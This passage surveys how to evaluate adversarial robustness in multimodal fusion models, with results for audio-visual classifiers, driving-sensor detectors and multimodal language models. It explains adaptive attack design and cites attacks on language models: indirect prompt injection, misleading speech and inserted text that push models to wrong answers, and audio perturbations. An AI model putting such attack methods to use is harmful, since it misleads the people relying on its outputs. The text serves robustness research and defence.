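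The second is the accuracy of a separate model trained without that modality. Yang, Lin and colleagues call this the oracle, because using it amounts to knowing in advance which input to ignore. Their action recogniser named the right verb in 59.0% of clean clips, and a model trained without the frames did so in 55.8%. When they attacked the frames, the accuracy of a standard model that concatenates features fell to 0.1%. Training without the frames lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, so nearly all of the damage came from the attacked frames misleading the model.

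If an attacked model scores lower than it does with the input removed, the attacked input is misleading it. A score below the oracle's is also bad, because the model would have done better if it had been trained without the input. However, some of that gap may come from neglect of the other inputs during training. Suppose the oracle scores 56%, while the full model scores 35% with the sound removed and 40% with the sound attacked. The attacked sound is still better than none, and the main problem is that training left the other encoders weak.

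A defended model can outperform the oracle, which Yang, Lin and colleagues label an upper bound. Under a weaker attack on the frames, their defended model reached 58.0% on verbs, compared with the oracle's 55.8%. Perturbed frames can still contain useful information, but the oracle doesn't receive those frames.

### Attacks that are too weak

Some models resist FGSM almost perfectly but fail against an iterated attack. An iterated attack can also stop before it converges. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) includes evaluations that used only 7 or 10 steps of PGD among its examples of this problem. Yang, Lin and colleagues also used 10 steps, so the robust accuracies they reported for their defended models may be too high. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same.

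The choice of loss also matters, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the fused margin grows. This slows the training of a neglected encoder, and it can also hinder an attack. With two classes and a fused margin of 3.5, the gradient contains a factor of about 0.03. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces the factor to below 10⁻¹⁵. PGD can normalise a small gradient, but it can't recover one that the computer has rounded to zero.

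Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. One model had a clean accuracy of 81.3%, which a strong attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered only to 79.7%. The same kind of attack with a different loss lowered it to 41.2%.

Vanishing gradients are a particular concern for margin-based regularisation, which enlarges margins on purpose. A model trained this way might seem robust to cross-entropy attacks only because its gradients have vanished. The tester should therefore also run an attack that lowers the fused margin directly. Croce and Hein divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss. Their loss needs at least three classes, so the plain margin is better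 suited to a two-class task.

### Gradients that carry no signal

Some defences block gradient attacks without removing the successful perturbations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which this happens, and each could arise in a fusion model:

- A step with no useful derivative, such as a gate that switches a modality fully on or off. The attacker can run the real gate forwards and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
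- Randomness, such as dropping a modality at random for each prediction. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.
- A long chain of repeated processing, such as a loop that cleans up the input, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of variables that avoid the loop.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

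Several symptoms can reveal a faulty attack:

| Symptom | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| One step succeeds more often than many steps | The search gets stuck | Smaller steps and random starting points |
| More steps keep raising the success rate | The search stops too early | More steps, until the rate levels off |
| Random or gradient-free search succeeds where gradients fail | The gradient is misleading | A different loss, or one of the remedies above |
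| A larger budget lowers the success rate | The search is faulty, since a larger budget includes every smaller change | Starting from the perturbation found with the smaller budget |
| A successful perturbation appears midway, but the attack reports failure | The software returns the last attempt instead of the best | Keeping the best attempt |

The last problem is an ordinary bug that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries. They also warn that passing these checks doesn't prove a model is robust, because the checks cover only known problems.

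*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) offers a more direct test. The tester modifies the model so that adversarial examples are guaranteed to exist, then checks whether the attack finds them. This test could have exposed 11 of 13 weak evaluations in published papers.

### Attacks that ignore the defence

An adaptive attack targets the particular defence in front of it. Yang, Lin and colleagues ran both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on three defended action recognisers. For the non-adaptive version, they perturbed the frames to fool a classifier that used only frames, then gave the result to the fused model. The adaptive version used the gradients of the whole defended model. The table gives the share of clips in which the model named both the verb and the noun correctly:

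| Defence | Non-adaptive attack on frames | Adaptive attack on frames |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembling layer with robust training | 21.1% | 6.6% |
| Gated fusion with robust training | 22.7% | 6.2% |
| Their own method, which detects the inconsistent input | 24.5% | 16.8% |

The three defences look almost equally good against the non-adaptive attack, but the adaptive attack shows a large gap between them and reverses the order of the first two.

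An adaptive attack can still be too weak to test a defence properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they studied, although the designers of nearly all of them had already tested them with adaptive attacks. The attacks that succeeded were usually simpler than the designers' own. Often the designers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it. No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated.

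They advise attacking the whole defence at once, finding the one or two parts it depends on, and choosing a loss that rises as the attack gets closer to success. One of their techniques would suit an attack on a fusion model that checks for disagreement between its inputs. The attacker picks a genuine recording from another class and perturbs the soundtrack until its internal features match that recording's. For example, the soundtrack of a guitar video could be given the features of an ordinary violin. A detector that only checks for unnatural features would miss this, because it would have to detect the mismatch between the sound and the video.

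Non-adaptive testing is still common. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many academic evaluations rely on it in research on indirect prompt injection, where malicious instructions are hidden in material that a model reads. Testers can adapt attacks without gradients. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker knows how the defence works and refines each attack over up to ten rounds of queries. Adaptive attacks can also have bugs, as *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) points out, so they need the same checks as any other attack.

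### Examples the model already got wrong

Errors on clean data can distort a score in either direction. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 40% to 30% under attack and another's falls from 90% to 75%. The first model loses fewer percentage points, but it loses a quarter of its correct answers and the second loses only a sixth. Measuring the drop over all examples therefore makes the first model look more robust, because it had fewer correct answers to lose.

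The opposite mistake is to count every wrong answer after the attack as a success for the attacker, including those that were already wrong before it. *FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by calculating success rates only over examples that the model answers correctly when clean. However, each model is then tested on a different set of examples, and a weak model may be tested only on easy ones. Reporting clean and robust accuracy over the full test set alongside the success rate lets readers also compare models on the same examples.

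### A sound minimum suite

AutoAttack, the standard package that Croce and Hein introduced, combines four attacks and counts an example as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps, halve them when progress slows, and resume from the best point so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the rescaled margin and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients.

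Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Using four different attacks mattered, because the cross-entropy attack alone overestimated one model's robust accuracy by 89 points compared with the best of the four.

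AutoAttack is meant as a minimum test, and the leaderboard RobustBench treats it that way. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known accuracy for each of more than 120 models.

AutoAttack takes a single image as input. To use it on one modality, a tester can hold the other inputs fixed for each example and treat the model as a function of the attacked input alone. The tester also has to set the right range of values, since a spectrogram's values don't run from 0 to 1 as an image's do. For text, the tester has to search over word replacements instead of taking gradient steps.

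A sound minimum for each modality would therefore be:

- an iterated attack on the cross-entropy loss and another on the margin, both with several random starts and enough steps to level off
- a gradient-free attack
- an attack transferred from a model that uses only that modality, which should do worse than the direct attacks
- for any model with a defence, at least one attack designed around that defence

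### Models that generate text

A vision-language model answers questions about an image by generating text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The usual attack raises the cross-entropy loss of the whole correct answer, summed over its tokens. This can understate the model's vulnerability, because most tokens don't decide whether the answer is right.

Suppose the correct answer is "The instrument is a guitar". A perturbation could greatly raise the loss on the first word by making the model begin with "It's" instead. The attack would seem to be making progress, but the model might still answer correctly with "It's a guitar", in which case part of the attack's budget has gone into changing the phrasing.

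Zhang, Li and colleagues concentrate on the point where a right answer and a wrong one first differ. Here that is the word after "The instrument is a", and the attacker maximises:

log p(violin | image, question, "The instrument is a") − log p(guitar | image, question, "The instrument is a")

This is a margin between two words, like the margin between two classes in a classifier. In models that mix image and text deeply, attacking this margin broke an average of 24.6% of the examples the models had answered correctly without an attack, not counting those already broken by two standard pixel attacks. It was weaker than the whole-answer attack on at least one other model, so a tester should run both and count an example as broken if either succeeds.

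The new loss assumes a particular wording, but the model may phrase its answer differently. An attack should therefore be judged by whether the answer the model generates is wrong, not by the value of the loss.

### Checklist

- State which raw inputs the attacker can change, and recompute any other modality derived from them.
- Give each modality's budget with its norm, units and preprocessing, and plot accuracy over a range of budgets.
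- Mark a perceptual or physical limit on each curve.
- Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy for each modality, and the share of examples that survive attacks on every modality.
- Give the accuracy with the attacked modality removed and the accuracy of a model trained without it.
- Use several different attacks, including one on the margin, one without gradients and one adapted to the defence.
- Double the number of steps, and check for the symptoms of a faulty attack.
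- For a model that generates text, attack the deciding word as well as the whole answer, and score the generated answer.

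## Test results for audio-visual classifiers and sensor-fusion detectors

Few published tests would meet every item on the checklist. Most use only one or two attacks with a fixed number of steps, but this matters less when scores are low, as most in this area are. Many of the tests date from 2020 to 2023 and used models that are now old, but studies from 2025 and 2026 cover newer attacks, financial charts and driving sensors.

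### Digital attacks on models with three inputs

The fullest results on undefended models come from Yang, Lin and colleagues, who presented them at a 2021 conference. They tested models on three tasks. On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of 39,596 clips filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, the model predicts one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns for each clip. On KITTI, a driving dataset, it draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. On MOSI, a set of filmed movie reviews, it classifies the speaker's opinion as positive or negative.

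Each model was trained on clean data in the standard way and concatenated the features of its three inputs. The attack on text replaced one word per sentence. Attacks on the other inputs used 10-step PGD, with a strength of 8/256 for frames and optical flow, 0.8 for sound, and 16/256 for the KITTI inputs.

| Task and measure | Clean | Attack on one input |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, verb and noun both right | 30.2% | frames 0.0%, optical flow 0.0%, sound 0.0% |
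| KITTI, average precision for cars | 93.5 | camera 14.3, lidar depth 1.6, stereo depth 3.6 |
| MOSI, positive or negative | 79.8% | sound 56.9%, video 51.2%, text 39.5% |

(Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding real objects without reporting false ones. Lidar is the laser scanner.)

The text result on MOSI is worse than chance, but it probably overstates the weakness to text attacks. The attack first replaces the words that most influence the prediction, which may change the opinion the review expresses.

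Yang, Lin and colleagues also trained a separate model for each input and averaged the models' outputs, but this didn't help, as the additive formula predicts. Accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens still fell to 0.0% whichever input they attacked, and car detection fell to between 3.1 and 12.6. On MOSI, the averaged model scored 35.5% under the text attack, slightly worse than concatenation.

Averaging showed a benefit only on a more lenient measure. In their *Supplementary Materials*, Yang, Lin and colleagues count how often the correct verb is among the model's top five guesses. Under attack, this fell from 86.1% to between 21% and 25% for concatenation, and from 85.9% to between 48% and 64% for averaging. So with averaging, the clean inputs often kept the correct verb in the top five, even though the attacked input had pushed another verb above it.

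The attacker doesn't need to know how the model combines its inputs. Yang, Lin and colleagues also ran their non-adaptive attack, designed to fool a classifier for one modality, on the undefended EPIC-Kitchens model. Accuracy fell from 30.2% to 0.3% when the attack targeted the frames, 0.1% for the optical flow and 0.4% for the sound. But the attack used a pretrained encoder, so the test is weak evidence about attackers who have no access to one.

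Another attack perturbed the features directly, after the encoder and before the fusion step. Accuracy again fell to 0.0%, whichever input was attacked. This attack bypasses the encoder, so the failure comes from the fusion layer and the layers after it. The perturbation budget was fixed at 3 for every modality, so the significance of this result depends on the scale of the features.

Forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than causing any error. When the attack targeted the verb and noun of a randomly chosen clip, the concatenation model classified the verb correctly in 16% to 19% of clips and the averaging model in 23% to 25%. Yang, Lin and colleagues attribute most of this remaining accuracy to random targets that happened to match the true label. Such matches would raise both models' accuracy about equally, so the gap between them suggests that averaging makes it somewhat harder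 to force a chosen answer.

### Digital attacks on models with two inputs

*Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (Tian and Xu, 2021) tested classifiers that combine a video frame with a raw sound waveform. On MIT-MUSIC, a dataset of musicians playing one of 11 instruments, the model's clean accuracy was 88.5%. PGD attacks on the sound reduced this to 13.5%, and PGD attacks on the video reduced it to 1.9%.

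On MIT-MUSIC, a model trained on video alone scored 81.7% and one trained on sound alone scored 59.6%. The fused model scored 13.5% under a PGD attack on sound, 68 points below the video-only model. The ordering was the same on Kinetics-Sounds, where attacking sound reduced accuracy from 72.4% to 6.2% and attacking video reduced it to 1.9%. A variant of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next reduced accuracy on MIT-MUSIC further, from 13.5% to 6.7%.

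More recent work also found that models relied mainly on video. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, blanked out up to 30% of each Kinetics-Sounds clip. Blanking the video reduced accuracy by 12.3 points more than blanking the same share of the sound. This test measures how much the model relies on each input, but not how easily an attacker can exploit that input.

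Zhang, Liang and colleagues perturbed both inputs together, so their attacks aren't single-modality results, but they are more useful for judging what an attacker has to know. They built eight models from two image encoders, two sound encoders and two fusion rules (adding features or concatenating them). One step of FGSM fooled the model it was designed for 78.3% of the time and the other seven 31.7% of the time on average. When they used seven models to design a stronger attack on the eighth, it succeeded every time. But all eight models use the same few encoder designs, so the attacker already had components closely related to every part of the target.

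In their 2020 test of MFNet, the network with a colour and a thermal camera, Yu and colleagues measured mean intersection over union (mIoU) across nine classes. For each class this divides the area where prediction and truth agree by the total area that either one covers, and then it averages over the classes. The clean score was about 0.38. The table gives the scores under PGD, with the l∞ budget in brightness levels out of 255:

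| Budget | Colour camera only | Thermal camera only | Both cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.199 | 0.208 | 0.132 |
| 20 | 0.139 | 0.153 | 0.104 |
| 40 | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.103 |

A network that labelled every pixel as background could score at most 1/9, or 0.11. Attacking the colour camera alone at the largest budget made the output about as useless as that, and attacking both cameras hardly made it worse. However, a change of 40 brightness levels is large enough that people would probably see it.

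The scores at the smallest budget likely overstate robustness. FGSM reduced the colour-camera score to 0.158 in one step, which is lower than PGD reached in many steps, so the PGD search probably got stuck at a weaker perturbation.

For models that take an image and a text, Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*, introduced a framework called MUROAN. Its attack doesn't add small perturbations. It searches for the fewest pieces of the image or text whose removal changes the answer. They tried it on Pythia, which answers questions about pictures, and on two classifiers of hateful memes. They also ran a pixel attack on the image alone and a word-replacement attack on the text alone. The table gives the share of examples on which each attack succeeded:

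| Model | MUROAN (either or both inputs) | Image only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 100% | 79.8% | 49.3% |
| Late-fusion meme classifier | 97.3% | 59.1% | 0% |
| MMBT meme classifier | 83.3% | 47.2% | 0% |

MUROAN removed an average of 1.2% of the input for Pythia, 16.9% for the late-fusion classifier and 5.7% for MMBT. Vishwamitra and colleagues contrast this with the pixel attack, which altered more than 90% of the input, and conclude that testing a model with attacks on one modality overestimates its robustness. These percentages are not really comparable, since the pixel attack changes almost all of the input very slightly, while MUROAN removes a few parts entirely.

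Another problem with removal is that deleting the words that make a meme hateful can leave a meme that isn't hateful, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer. The image-only and text-only columns are better evidence about single-modality attacks. They suggest that the image is the easier target, but the 0% for text may only mean that the word-replacement attack was too weak, since MUROAN found memes for which removing words alone changed the classifier's answer.

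### Early and late fusion under the same attack

Late fusion often holds up better when researchers compare it directly with early fusion. Yang and colleagues treated two to five frames from a video as separate inputs and attacked one of them. Their early-fusion network joined the frames before any processing. The late-fusion network processed each frame by itself and averaged the outputs. On UCF-101, a collection of action clips, they found:

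| Frames | Early fusion, clean → attacked | Late fusion, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.7% → 16.3% | 72.4% → 46.9% |
| 5 | 70.9% → 22.5% | 73.5% → 67.0% |

With five frames, late fusion kept about 91% of its clean accuracy, the clearest case in the literature of spare inputs protecting an undefended model. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that late fusion keeps the attacked input from affecting the features of the clean ones. They found a similar gap on MOSI, where a transformer that mixed video, sound and text early scored 15.9% under a sound attack and 18.2% under a video attack, compared with 56.9% and 51.2% for the late-fusion model.

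*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, February 2026) shows both the benefit and its limits. Ma trained networks to predict whether the Shanghai gold price would rise or fall the next day. Each network saw two images of the same 15 trading days, one a chart of prices and volume and the other a grid of technical indicators. Ma kept only days on which the price moved by at least 0.6%, because smaller moves are close to noise.

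The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing and −1 when every prediction is wrong. The attack was PGD with tiny l∞ budgets, starting at a quarter of one brightness level.

| Network and fusion | Attacked image | Clean | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, early | Chart | 0.089 | 0.030 | −0.104 |
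| Small network, early | Indicators | 0.089 | 0.033 | −0.094 |
| Small network, late | Chart | 0.121 | 0.081 | −0.029 |
| Small network, late | Indicators | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| ResNet-18, late | Chart | 0.095 | −0.211 | −0.774 |
| ResNet-18, late | Indicators | 0.095 | −0.959 | −1.000 |

In the small network, late fusion reduced the effect of both attacks, and the network kept most of its clean performance when the indicators were attacked. In ResNet-18, a deeper network pretrained on photographs, attacking the indicators made nearly every prediction wrong at the smallest budget. A ResNet-18 given only the indicators scored −0.999 under that attack, so adding a clean chart helped very little.

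The late-fusion networks in the table also had an extra training term that rewarded agreement between the two encoders. Ma found that this term mattered less than keeping the encoders separate. A bigger reservation is that all these networks were barely better than guessing even before the attack. Ma also presents the attack as a stress test of the images, not as something a real trader could do, because anyone who tampered with the underlying prices would change both images at once.

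### Patches, blur and spoofed signals in driving systems

An attacker targeting a car may be able to put something in the road but not edit the camera's pixels. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) designed printable patches to attack detectors that combine cameras with lidar. A patch can carry any pattern, so the attack budget limits its area and position rather than how much the pixels change. The attack does not alter the lidar data.

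Their main experiments were still digital. They took 375 frames from nuScenes, a driving dataset, and rendered each patch into the images as it would appear from the car. One attack placed the patch on the road or elsewhere in the background to try to hide anything nearby, and the other attached it to one target object. The table gives mean average precision (mAP, here from 0 to 1) for the background patch and the detector's confidence in the target for the object patch.

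| Detector | mAP, background patch | Confidence, object patch |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

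Background patches greatly reduced the detection performance of the two BEVFusion models but barely affected the other four fusion models. Cheng and colleagues predicted this split with a sensitivity map. To make the map, they optimised a perturbation together with a mask that controls where it applies, and penalised large masks. The parts of the mask that remained marked the pixels an attacker can use. These pixels covered the whole scene for the two BEVFusion models, but were mostly on cars and pedestrians for the other four.

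Patches on the object worked against every model. Confidence fell by 79% on average in the fusion models and by 90% in the camera-only model, so adding lidar helped only a little, even though it still captured the object clearly.

In a much smaller physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed pedestrians on a closed road, with and without a real patch, and substituted the photographs for the front-camera images in 30 frames. Average confidence in three pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The lidar readings still came from the original dataset, and the researchers placed people in similar positions to match it. The result shows that the patch still lowers detection confidence after being printed and photographed. No car drove past the patch, so the test doesn't show how a moving vehicle would respond over many frames.

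Newer work covers other sensors, mostly in simulation. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two object detectors and three depth estimators on nuScenes, changing one sensor at a time. They applied three perturbations to the radar points and eight to the camera images, including distortion from an extra lens and the kind of motion blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser.

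Moderate camera attacks severely degraded both tasks, while the radar attacks had smaller effects, especially on object detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' heavy dependence on detailed camera features and to the filtering and confidence weighting that the models apply to sparse radar points. None of these attacks used the models' gradients, so the camera results are not worst cases. The mild radar results are weak evidence of safety for the same reason, and because a model that makes little use of radar will look robust to radar attacks.

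*ATLAS* (2026) provides a benchmark that simulates an attacker adding or removing lidar points in recorded drives, within limits based on the capabilities of real spoofing hardware. Its targets include camera-lidar fusion detectors. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) uses a single physically plausible 3D object to degrade both camera-only and camera-lidar detectors. This is not a single-modality attack, because the object alters what both sensors record, but it shows that physical attackers need not limit themselves to one sensor. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey of more than 500 papers by Li, Zheng and colleagues, lists the fragility of multimodal perception among the field's overlooked problems.

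### Which input is weakest

No modality always fails first. The input that works best by itself is a better guess than any fixed modality, because ordinary training tends to make the model rely on it. The table compares the input that works best by itself with the one that failed first, in the tests where researchers measured both.

| Test | Best input alone, clean | Weakest input under attack |
|---|---|---|
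| MIT-MUSIC and Kinetics-Sounds (Tian and Xu) | Video | Video |
| MOSI (Yang and colleagues) | Text | Text |
| KITTI cars (Yang and colleagues) | Camera | Lidar depth |
| Gold price, ResNet-18 (Ma) | Indicators | Indicators |
| Gold price, small network (Ma) | Chart | Chart |

The exception is KITTI, where the camera alone scored 92.9 for cars and was the hardest input to attack. All three inputs had the same numerical attack budget, so this ranking may only reflect the different units they are measured in. The text result on MOSI has a similar problem.

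The gold-price rows are also less reliable than they look. When Ma repeated the test on days with moves of at least 0.8%, the chart was still the small late-fusion network's weak point, even though the indicators alone now did slightly better on clean data. The differences between the single-image networks were within the variation between training runs.

An input that contributes little to clean accuracy can still be a serious weakness. A version of BEVFusion-PKU with cameras only had an mAP of 0.227 on nuScenes, compared with 0.649 for lidar only and 0.679 for both. Random noise in the lidar data also hurt fusion models far more than random noise in the images. By either measure the cameras look unimportant, yet a patch seen only by the cameras took away more than half of this detector's mAP in the attacked scenes. (Cheng and colleagues didn't run an equivalent attack on the lidar, so they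 show that the camera is weak and not that it is the weaker of the two.)

### Redundancy, task difficulty and the encoder

Overlapping information between inputs was not enough to protect the models that Yang, Lin and colleagues tested. The KITTI detector had the most overlap of the three. Without the camera image, a detector trained on the two depth maps still scored 90.4 for cars, compared with 93.5 for all three inputs. EPIC-Kitchens has less overlap, and removing the frames lowered accuracy from 30.2% to 21.9%. Both models' performance collapsed when a single input was attacked. The overlap did make it easier for the researchers' odd-one-out defence to identify the attacked input, so redundancy is useful to a model that has learned to check for disagreement between inputs.

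The five-frame result on UCF-101 supports the opposite conclusion, but its inputs were unusual. Frames from one clip are nearly identical, so each is likely to favour the same class by a similar amount. An attack on one frame then has to outweigh four clean margins of about the same size. Sound, optical flow and video rarely contribute so evenly. On EPIC-Kitchens, for instance, optical flow alone identified 53.2% of verbs and sound alone 40.7%.

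Task difficulty has a clearer effect. Yang, Lin and colleagues scored the same MOSI reviews on a two-class and a seven-class scale with the same attack budgets, which makes the comparison fairly direct. Under the sound attack, two-class accuracy fell to 71% of its clean value and seven-class accuracy to 43%. Under the text attack, they fell to 49% and 20%. With more classes, more wrong answers score close to the correct one, and the attacker needs to raise only one of them above it.

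However, an easy set of classes doesn't guarantee robustness. Ma's task has only two classes, and ResNet-18 still got everything wrong. The small network, also with late fusion, faced the same images, classes and budget, and kept most of its performance under the attack on the indicators. The main remaining difference is the encoder. In terms of the vulnerability indicator, ResNet-18 probably has a much larger Lipschitz constant for the indicator image, so a quarter of a brightness level is enough to outweigh anything the clean chart contributes. Ma didn't measure that constant, so this explanation is likely but not established.

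## Test results for multimodal language models and shared encoders

In a multimodal language model, an encoder turns each image, recording or video into a series of tokens, each a list of features, and a small connector network converts these to the format of the language model's word tokens. The language model then processes all the tokens together, and its attention layers mix information between them, giving some more weight than others. The model therefore produces a single score for each possible next word, with no separate scores from the sound, the image or the question.

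In a shared encoder, each modality has its own encoder, but training places all the outputs in one embedding space, so the sound of barking ends up near a picture of a dog. The model can classify each input by itself, which gives a score per input.

### Noise added to the soundtrack

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked only the audio input of three audio-video-language models, VideoLLAMA2, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni, leaving the video and the question unchanged. They optimised a single ten-second perturbation over many training clips, then looped it over every test clip. The attacker had full access to the model, and an attack counted as successful if it changed a correct answer to any wrong one.

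The experiments used six objectives, each aimed at a different part of the model. The table gives the success rates for VideoLLAMA2 on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos of real scenes.

| Objective | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change the audio encoder's output | 89.1% |
| Increase attention to the sound | 56.2% |
| Reduce attention to the video | 18.7% |
| Randomise the attention pattern | 17.2% |
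| Change the language model's internal features | 15.1% |
| Lower the probability of the correct answer | 10.3% |
| All six together | 96.0% |

The combined attack reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%. Random guessing would be more accurate, so the attack did more than remove useful sound. The model's average confidence in the wrong answers was still 0.85, compared with 0.93 before the attack.

However, these perturbations are large. The limits on their size ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, where 1.0 is the full range of the waveform. The added sound had about 1.5 times the energy of the original soundtrack in the encoder attack, and about 4 times in the combined attack. A listener would almost certainly notice a second sound as loud as the first, although Hussain and colleagues describe some of their attacks as having low perceptual distortion, partly because the spectrograms scored well on a measure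 of image similarity. The encoder attack also raised the word error rate of Whisper, a speech recogniser, by about 96 percentage points.

Loudness is probably only part of the explanation, though. An encoder attack optimised on Music-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances, succeeded 89.1% of the time there but only 2.3% on AVQA. The combined attack optimised on AVQA succeeded 13.8% of the time on Music-AVQA. So the 96% figure applies to one model on one dataset, and the perturbation has to suit the kind of sound it covers.

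The ranking of the objectives is less reliable than it looks. Lowering the probability of the correct answer had the lowest success rate in the table, 10.3%, but its success depended heavily on how long the optimisation ran. It reached 93.2% with more training clips and 500,000 steps instead of 300,000. The audio encoder is clearly a weak point, but these results don't show that the other routes are much safer.

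The answer-probability attack succeeded only 5.1% of the time against Qwen 2.5 Omni and 4.4% of the time against Qwen 3 Omni. These low rates could mean that the models are robust or that the optimisation stopped too early. There is some evidence that their audio encoders are robust. Attacks designed for each audio encoder reduced the similarity between clean and attacked features to 0.50 in VideoLLAMA2, but only to 0.74 in Qwen 2.5 Omni and 0.93 in Qwen 3 Omni.

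Perturbations designed for one model transferred poorly to another, succeeding between 1.1% and 4.6% of the time. But these were also answer-probability attacks, which rarely worked even on the model they were designed for. A fairer test would transfer the version that reached 93.2%.

### Misleading speech

Adding speech to a model's input can mislead it where adding noise fails. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) mixed synthetic speech into the soundtrack and left the video unchanged. The attacker needs no access to the model, and the attack is limited by what the voice says rather than by a norm on the change to the audio. On WorldSense, a multiple-choice test that uses both sound and video, the voice repeated "The answer is" followed by a wrong option. The table shows how often each model chose that option.

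| Model | Clean | With misleading speech |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 14.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.0% | 32.2% |

The Qwen models' resistance to noise is therefore weak evidence that they resist other changes to the same input. Good speech recognition may make this attack easier. PandaGPT, an older model, hardly changed its answers, and Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to its poor understanding of speech.

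Results on WorldSense may overstate the problem, because speech can be legitimate evidence in a question about sound and video. MMA-Bench is a stricter test because some of its questions are purely visual. On those questions, the voice named a wrong object. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave that answer only 0.15% of the time, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did so 24.3% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 76.7% to 63.8%.

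The weakest input varied by model. Chen and Ghadiyaram delivered the same wrong answer through the text prompt, speech or on-screen text. On WorldSense, the text prompt worked best against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and on-screen text worked best against Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### Pixel attacks and the depth of fusion

In *FusionAudit*, Zhang and colleagues tested 18 open-weight vision-language models on 1,500 questions about charts, documents and other images. They kept the question fixed and changed only the image. They sorted the models into three levels by how deeply image and text mix:

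- **Shallow:** a connector joins a vision encoder to a language model that already exists, as in LLaVA-1.5.
- **Intermediate:** the model trains on images and text together at large scale, but image features enter the language model only once, as in Qwen2.5-VL.
- **Deep:** image features enter again at several layers, as in Qwen3-VL, or image and text share layers from the start.

Three attacks altered pixels, each with an l∞ budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. One changed the vision encoder's output, another raised the loss on the whole correct answer, and the third was the deciding-word attack described earlier. Two other attacks put a wrong answer into the image as text, either pasted on top or blended into the scene by an image generator. The table gives the average share of originally correct answers that each attack made incorrect.

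| Fusion | Models | Encoder attack | Whole-answer attack | Deciding-word attack | Any attack, including inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 4 | 45.2% | 69.0% | 88.8% | 97.0% |
| Intermediate | 7 | 40.7% | 54.2% | 73.7% | 88.4% |
| Deep | 7 | 16.5% | 39.8% | 56.8% | 75.6% |

Inserted text has no pixel budget, so the last column doesn't measure pixel robustness. The answers that only the deciding-word attack broke can't overlap with those that the whole-answer attack broke, so the two shares can be added. For each model, the pixel attacks together broke at least this sum or the share broken by the best single pixel attack, whichever is larger. These minimums average about 90%, 80% and 66%.

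These attacks were reasonably thorough, because raising the number of steps from 40 to 50 increased the average success of the deciding-word attack by less than 3 percentage points at every level. However, the tests did not include a gradient-free pixel attack, so the true figures may be higher.

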